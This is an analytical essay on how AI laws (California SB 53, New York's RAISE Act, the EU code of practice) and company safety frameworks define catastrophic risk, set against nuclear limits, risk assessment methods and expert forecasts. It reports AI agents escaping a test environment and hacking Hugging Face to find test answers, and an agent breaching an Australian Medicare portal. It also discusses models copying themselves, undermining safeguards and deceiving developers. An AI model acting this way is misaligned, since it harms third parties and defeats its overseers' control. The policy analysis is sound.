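Walske's limits cover faults in the weapon, not a president who orders an attack because of a false warning. AI could increase that danger if it helps to detect missiles or advise commanders. Governments have responded with promises about who decides. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, there was no sign of a new nuclear review when the second Trump administration published its defence strategy.

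These promises would prevent a government from letting a machine launch missiles by itself, but they don't limit how often a machine may mislead the person in charge. Suppose an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once every ten years, and officers catch 99 out of 100 false reports. A false report would then reach the president about once every 1,000 years. If the officers came to trust the system and caught only 90 out of 100, one would reach the president about once a century, even though a human would still decide whether to launch.

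## Harm thresholds in AI laws and company safety frameworks

Carl Walske's safety limits for nuclear weapons set a maximum probability. California's law on advanced AI instead sets how many deaths or how much damage counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely a catastrophe must be before developers have to plan for it. New York has adopted the same definition. The European Union's code of practice calls for likelihood estimates but lets each company decide which likelihoods are acceptable.

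### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

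- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Summaries of the law can obscure its requirement that the harm happen in a specified way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists evading control alongside deaths and damage, as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a model that escapes control but does no harm has not caused a catastrophe. A medical model that recommends a fatal dose to 60 patients probably hasn't either, because it followed its instructions and didn't help anyone build a weapon.

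An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law lowered that threshold to more than 50 but kept the one for damage at $1 billion. This doubled the amount of damage that the law implicitly treats as equal to one death or serious injury, from $10 million to $20 million.

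The words "single incident" may be harder to interpret than either figure. Suppose a flaw in one model does $10 million of damage at each of 200 companies over a month. The total is $2 billion, but a court might count 200 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. Insurers face the same problem when they decide which claims to group together.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A new office in New York's financial regulator will administer the law, and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

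Congress could still override both laws. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, its sponsors introduced the part on oversight of frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*). A Senate draft reported in September would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

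### Foreseeable, but with no return period

The California and New York laws use the words "foreseeable and material" instead of setting a minimum probability. Suppose a developer believes its new model has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion cyberattack. A reactor with that yearly chance of core damage would exceed the American limit of 1 in 10,000. An AI developer has no such limit for comparison and no set number of years over which to total the risk, so two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about whether it is material.

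An earlier version of New York's bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Few people would call a 1 in 5,000 event probable, but many would call it foreseeable, so New York brought rarer disasters within its law by adopting California's wording.

Foreseeability is a difficult standard to apply. Japanese judges who considered the same 2002 earthquake assessment disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on it. There is still a good case for using foreseeability in AI law, because a numerical threshold would be harder to enforce. If the law ignored risks below 1 in 10,000, a developer could estimate its risk at 1 in 11,000, and no inspector would have the data to refute that. Foreseeability depends more on what the company knew, which investigators can establish from test results and internal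 warnings. Once a model has escaped one test environment, its developer will struggle to argue that a second escape was unforeseeable.

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control broadly, with no minimum number of deaths.

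Signatories to the code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, must have frameworks that ensure the risks "are acceptable". They estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk and decide whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Following the same steps, one company could accept a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster and another only a 1 in a million chance. Regulators can question the choice, but they have no official figure to hold a company to.

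### What companies count as severe

Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk, but large developers set the thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The bill requires them to publish these thresholds in a framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave almost the same figures as examples of a catastrophe. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also refers to severe harm but sets no general figure. If an attack killed 500 people with a model's help, the death toll would be about ten times California's threshold but would fall short of OpenAI's definition. A company that planned only for its own definition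 could miss disasters that the law requires it to consider.

All three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model typically reaches one when it could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Companies can act on these thresholds because testers can measure how much a model helps volunteers with related tasks, even though they can't measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many of those attempts will succeed.

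However, a model's risk depends on more than its capabilities. A threshold based only on capabilities could require the same safeguards for a model with a thousand users and an equally capable one with a billion, even though the second gives far more people the chance to misuse it. A company could correct for this by requiring stronger safeguards as the number of users grows.

Loss of control fits this approach less well than weapons do. OpenAI's 2025 framework fully tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the company can measure the relevant capability. OpenAI placed several abilities relevant to loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards, in a separate group for further research. Google DeepMind's framework describes levels of reasoning at which a model might be able to undermine human control, but its approach to them is exploratory. Anthropic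 has tried to judge the risk directly. In a 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, it said there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It gave no numerical range for that risk, so a reader can't tell whether it means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

### Turning judgements into numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted the method that engineers use for reactors and built it into a spreadsheet. The assessment has four main steps:

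1. Assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could harm. For each, they consider what could go wrong if it reached its highest plausible level.
2. They describe a chain of events that leads from the AI system to the harm.
3. They give the outcome one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten.
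4. The spreadsheet converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and reports the highest.

The likelihood comes from multiplying the chances of the steps in the chain, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose assessors think that, within a year, an AI agent has a 50% chance of being able to escape its test environment. If it can, they give it a 2% chance of doing so and disrupting a hospital network, and if that happens, a 5% chance that at least 20 patients die. The overall chance is

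0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. The table shows the risk level for an event in that likelihood band at each level of severity.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Risk level if the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 2 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 3 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 4 |
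| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 5 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 6 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | 8 |

The hospital scenario gets a 3. California's threshold for a catastrophe also falls in the second severity level, while OpenAI's figures are at level 3 or 4. (The $40 billion at level 4 may be a misprint for $400 billion, since levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million.)

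Some of the numbers in such a chain can come from tests. For example, if testers get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use the result as partial evidence for one step. The chance that patients die after a network failure would have to come from other evidence or expert opinion. When assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasons, revise their estimates and keep the highest that remains, which makes the method deliberately cautious.

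Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model, unlike a reactor, doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. They expect the results to be imprecise and not perfectly reproducible. When they described the spreadsheet, it was an early version in its first user tests. Its broad bands are a sensible response to these problems because they don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and the written reasons let an outsider challenge a particular step.

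The result also depends on two choices unrelated to the AI system. One is the planning horizon, which assessors set themselves. A constant risk of 1 in 2,000 a year becomes about 1 in 400 over five years, which raises the hospital scenario from risk level 3 to 4. The other is reporting the highest risk level instead of combining the scenarios. If a system had fifty independent scenarios like this one, the chance of at least one happening in a year would be about 1 in 40, which would rate a 5, but the spreadsheet would still show a 3. A fault tree avoids this problem because it combines the probabilities of the different routes to the same disaster.

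Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before an estimate of a model's risk can determine whether a company should release it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies set explicit limits on risk and use them to help choose capability thresholds. It recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are less reliable.

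For example, a company might accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose its experts think that, without safeguards, a model able to guide a beginner through such an attack would lead to one about every 200 years. The safeguards would then have to prevent 98% of these attacks before the company could release the model. If the true rate were one every 20 years, they would have to prevent 99.8%. The limit the company starts with is a moral and political choice, like the American safety goals for reactors, but the rate of attacks is an expert guess, and if it is wrong, the level of protection required of the safeguards will be wrong too.

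### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. California said in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

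The break-in involved two of the kinds of conduct listed in California's definition, since the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But there are no reports of deaths or injuries, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so it was not a catastrophe under the law. It also fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The incident is more significant as evidence of capability, because OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the automated discovery and use of such vulnerabilities as grounds for stronger safeguards.

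Whether the break-in was reportable is less clear. Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it kills or injures anyone. An escape that harms nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but a test of hacking skills may not qualify. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of an isolated environment is not deception, and the state could point to any steps the agents took to hide their actions.

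Senate Bill 53 would apparently not require a developer to report an incident in which its AI agent escaped, shut down a payment network and did $900 million of damage without hurting or deceiving anyone. The EU's reporting rules depend less on injuries. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious breach, though it is less clear how the rules apply to an experimental model that is not on sale.

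OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which have no 50-casualty threshold. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

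According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If nobody was hurt, many of the undisclosed incidents may have been too minor to count under Senate Bill 53. Regulators could still study them as near misses, but they couldn't estimate a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

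### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

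Nothing in that account suggests a catastrophe by California's definition. California law would also not have required a report of the breach unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even a much worse breach might not reach the catastrophe threshold, because the law counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, but not loss of privacy as such. If an agent copied the medical records of 10 million people, a court would have to decide whether the records were property and whether the damage averaged more than $100 per person.

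A report to California might not have helped Australia anyway. The 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to notice a breach and still report on time. Senate Bill 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. It lets state officials pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

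## Where forecasts of AI catastrophe fall on the official scales

California's definition of a catastrophe has no minimum likelihood, and governments that leave AI out of their emergency plans rarely give low odds as the reason. Researchers have been collecting estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe for years. Most of these estimates fall in bands that already contain other risks on the likelihood scale that Britain's National Risk Register uses for floods and pandemics.

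### What forecasters were asked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 people debated the risks. Some were experts in particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute. For extinction caused by AI, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

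In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from future AI advances, and the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The question had no date, so respondents may have had anything from the next twenty years to the next thousand in mind. A different group of 661 researchers estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, so the higher median must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. Only 15% of invited researchers took part, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this skewed the results much.

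The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest panel's answers, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute again asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, this time under two assumptions. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

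Forecasts depend on who is asked as much as on how the question is worded. People who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some staff at AI companies also give estimates far above the survey medians. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

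An official who asked a chatbot instead would get an answer that understates how much researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the same question the researchers were asked. Nine-tenths of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls.

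### From a century to five years

The register scores accidents and natural hazards by their chance over five years. If P is the chance of a catastrophe over n years and the risk is the same every year, the five-year chance is

1 − (1 − P)^(5/n)

There are 74 years between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, so a 5% chance by 2100 is about 0.35% over five years, in the second-lowest band (0.2–1%). If the same 5% falls within the next 15 years, it is 1.7% over five years, in the middle band (1–5%). A 0.5% chance by 2100 is 0.03% over five years, in the lowest band.

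| Forecast | Median | Over five years, if spread evenly | UK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.03% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.21% | 2 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.15% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022: same | 12% | 0.9% | 2 |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | 0.35%, if it means by 2100 | 2 |
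| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress: over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 0.14% | 1 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress: same | 10% | 0.7% | 2 |

Any forecast below about 2.9% by 2100 scores 1, and a forecast must reach about 14% to score 3. A 50% chance by 2100, the middle of the Harvard audience's range, still scores 3. Hubinger's figure would score 4, mainly because its deadline is short.

The bands make large disagreements look small. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it discuss their differences for eight weeks (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The sceptics put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1% and the concerned group put it at about 25%, a 250-fold difference. These estimates would score 1 and 3 on the register's scale.

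None of these scores would keep AI off the register, which already includes several risks from the lowest band. Other institutions' minimum probabilities would exclude some of the estimates. Spread evenly, a 5% chance by 2100 is about 1 in 1,400 a year. Federal rules in the United States require flood insurance only where the annual chance of a flood is at least 1 in 100, and European insurers' capital requirements cover losses only down to an annual chance of 1 in 200, so both would exclude a risk this rare. But it is seven times the American limit for core damage at a nuclear reactor, and the harm would be far greater. A 0.5% chance by 2100 is about 1 in 15,000 a year, which is below the reactor limit but well within the range of Dutch dike standards.

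Most of these questions are also of little use to emergency planners because they concern extinction, which hospitals and councils can do little about. The 2026 panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050 and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it does happen. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, which would score 4, the same as a pandemic.

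But that figure is for the whole world. If one in twenty such events hit Britain, the chance for Britain would be about 0.8%, which scores 2. Many of the events would not involve loss of control. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. They answered a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they may answer differently now.

### A risk that changes with the technology

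Spreading a forecast evenly over time makes sense for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in 2030 as in 2090, but AI will be a different technology in 2090. Forecasters who gave figures for several dates did not spread the risk evenly. The table shows, for each period, the average chance per five years of AI killing more than 10% of humanity. "By 2030" means by the end of that year. The figures are approximate because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.

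| Forecasters | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.006% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.21% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.09% | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In 2022, superforecasters thought each year of the 2030s and 2040s would be about thirty times as dangerous as each year before 2030. A British official who spread their forecast evenly over time would have used an average of 0.15%, overstating the risk for the next register and understating it for the one in 2035. With rapid progress, an even average understates the near-term risk instead. The experts' forecast of 10% by 2100 averages 0.7% over five years, but their forecast for the period to 2030 works out at 1.1%, which moves the risk up a band.

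A planner does not know how fast AI will progress. Suppose every scenario except rapid progress carries only the slow-progress risk of 0.09%. The combined risk still exceeds 0.2%, and so scores 2, if the planner gives rapid progress more than about an 11% chance.

Experts' views of the timing are spread over decades. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that this happens by 2100. If a 5% risk of catastrophe followed the same timetable, about 1.25 percentage points would fall before the end of 2039. That is about 0.5% over five years, compared with 0.35% if the risk is spread evenly, and both figures score 2. The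 timetable makes a bigger difference for somebody who expects the whole risk to fall within 15 years.

### The argument against using these numbers

Forecast probabilities of AI catastrophe are easy to convert to the official scales, but they may be worthless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

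One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past events, but there are none. Another is to work from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physicists can calculate how much energy it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. With AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

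The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record, but they argue that a good record shows almost nothing about rare events. Suppose that one forecaster knows the true chance of everything, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below a limit ε, here 1%. The second forecaster would rate a 1 in a million risk ten thousand times too high. But the limit changes only a share ε of the forecasts, and changes those only slightly, so the two forecasters' average scores differ by about ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two common scoring rules. Luck also affects an average score, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and about 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion.

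They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

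Evidence published since then partly supports them. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants who did well on those did not share a particular view about long-term risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument did not materially change either side's mind, and suggest that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought.

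But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that superforecasters' estimates deserve weight if anyone's do, which now looks doubtful. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters could underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its dangers, but their record on AI gives little reason to prefer their lower estimates of risk.

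### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty weakens this conclusion too, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The reader answered that such policies should also work if the risk is high.

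Another reply is that governments don't need a precise figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology they can't be confident of surviving. This is a low threshold, because the 1% is the chance of developing such a technology rather than the chance of disaster. The argument supports research and cheap precautions much better than it supports a ban, because justifying a ban would require some idea of how much danger it would remove.

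Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on what precautions the forecaster expects people to take. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth is the same whether or not anyone is watching, so astronomers can estimate it first and consider defences afterwards. AI developers work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product, so there is no natural figure for the risk without precautions. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4% because she expects governments to act, a government that uses that figure to justify doing nothing is misusing her forecast.

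Narayanan and Kapoor's argument roughly implies that no median in the tables above could justify a law halting AI development. This is persuasive, because such a law would place a heavy burden on people who could reasonably ask where the number came from. A register entry is a much smaller step that mainly takes officials' time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when the stakes are lower. Leaving AI off the register also implies a judgement about likelihood or harm, and officials have published even less support for that judgement than the forecasters have for theirs.

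### Belief and plausibility

Because the evidence was weak, RAND's researchers based their assessment for the US government on storylines rather than probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes keeping numbers but using more of them.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling a star next. But you can be sure of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence in favour supports just 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three sides you haven't seen.

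For a catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among confidence that it will happen (C), confidence that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

The die has C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6, which gives the three answers above. The formulas also show that experts with very different levels of ignorance can give the same probability. An expert with C = 25%, N = 75% and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. The first expert claims to understand the problem well, but the second has almost no evidence either way, which a minister would want to know before acting on the 25%.

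The weak part of the method is combining experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest represents confidence that there will be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, agree on safety with 68% and conflict over the remaining 29%. One standard rule treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Another discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, giving 4.2% for both. Lohn concedes that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that his measures, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

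He recommends that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

Suppose an assessor is judging whether an AI agent will disrupt British hospitals for a week at some point in the next five years, and puts 2% on the evidence for this, 60% on the evidence against it and 38% on ignorance. The Belief is then 2%, the Plausibility 40% and the probability about 3%. On the register, the range from 2% to 40% would run from the middle band to the top one, much like the existing range for a digital outage. This range doesn't help rank the risk, but a planner can compare it with the probability at which each precaution would pay for itself. The costs here are invented.

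| Precaution | Cost over five years | Damage it would prevent | Worth buying if the chance is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts and a shutdown drill | £2 million | £200 million | 1% | Buy |
| Spare systems at major hospitals | £150 million | £1 billion | 15% | Open |
| A duplicate network for every hospital | £1 billion | £2 billion | 50% | Don't buy |

The drill is worth buying on the positive evidence alone, and the duplicate network isn't worth buying even if everything unknown turns out badly, so only the spare systems are in dispute. The planner would have rejected them using the single figure of 3%. With the range, an official who wants protection against anything plausible would buy them, one who wants positive evidence first would not, and either might pay for research into how such agents spread. This use of the range works for one assessor, but Lohn warns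 that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, especially after combining the judgments of experts who disagree.

### Which decisions need a probability

Insurers need a probability to set a premium, and regulators need one to check whether a risk is within a limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year. Ranking AI against floods requires at least a rough probability for each. Deciding whether to delay or ban a technology requires two estimates of the risk, one with the measure and one without it.

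Many spending decisions depend only on whether the chance of a disaster is above some threshold, and people who disagree about the odds can still agree on that. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

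Other preparations, such as deciding who would telephone the developer or order a shutdown, require a scenario but no probability estimate. Planners still have to judge whether the scenario is plausible enough to justify an afternoon's exercise, but they would draw up the same contact list whether its probability was 0.03% or 1.7%.
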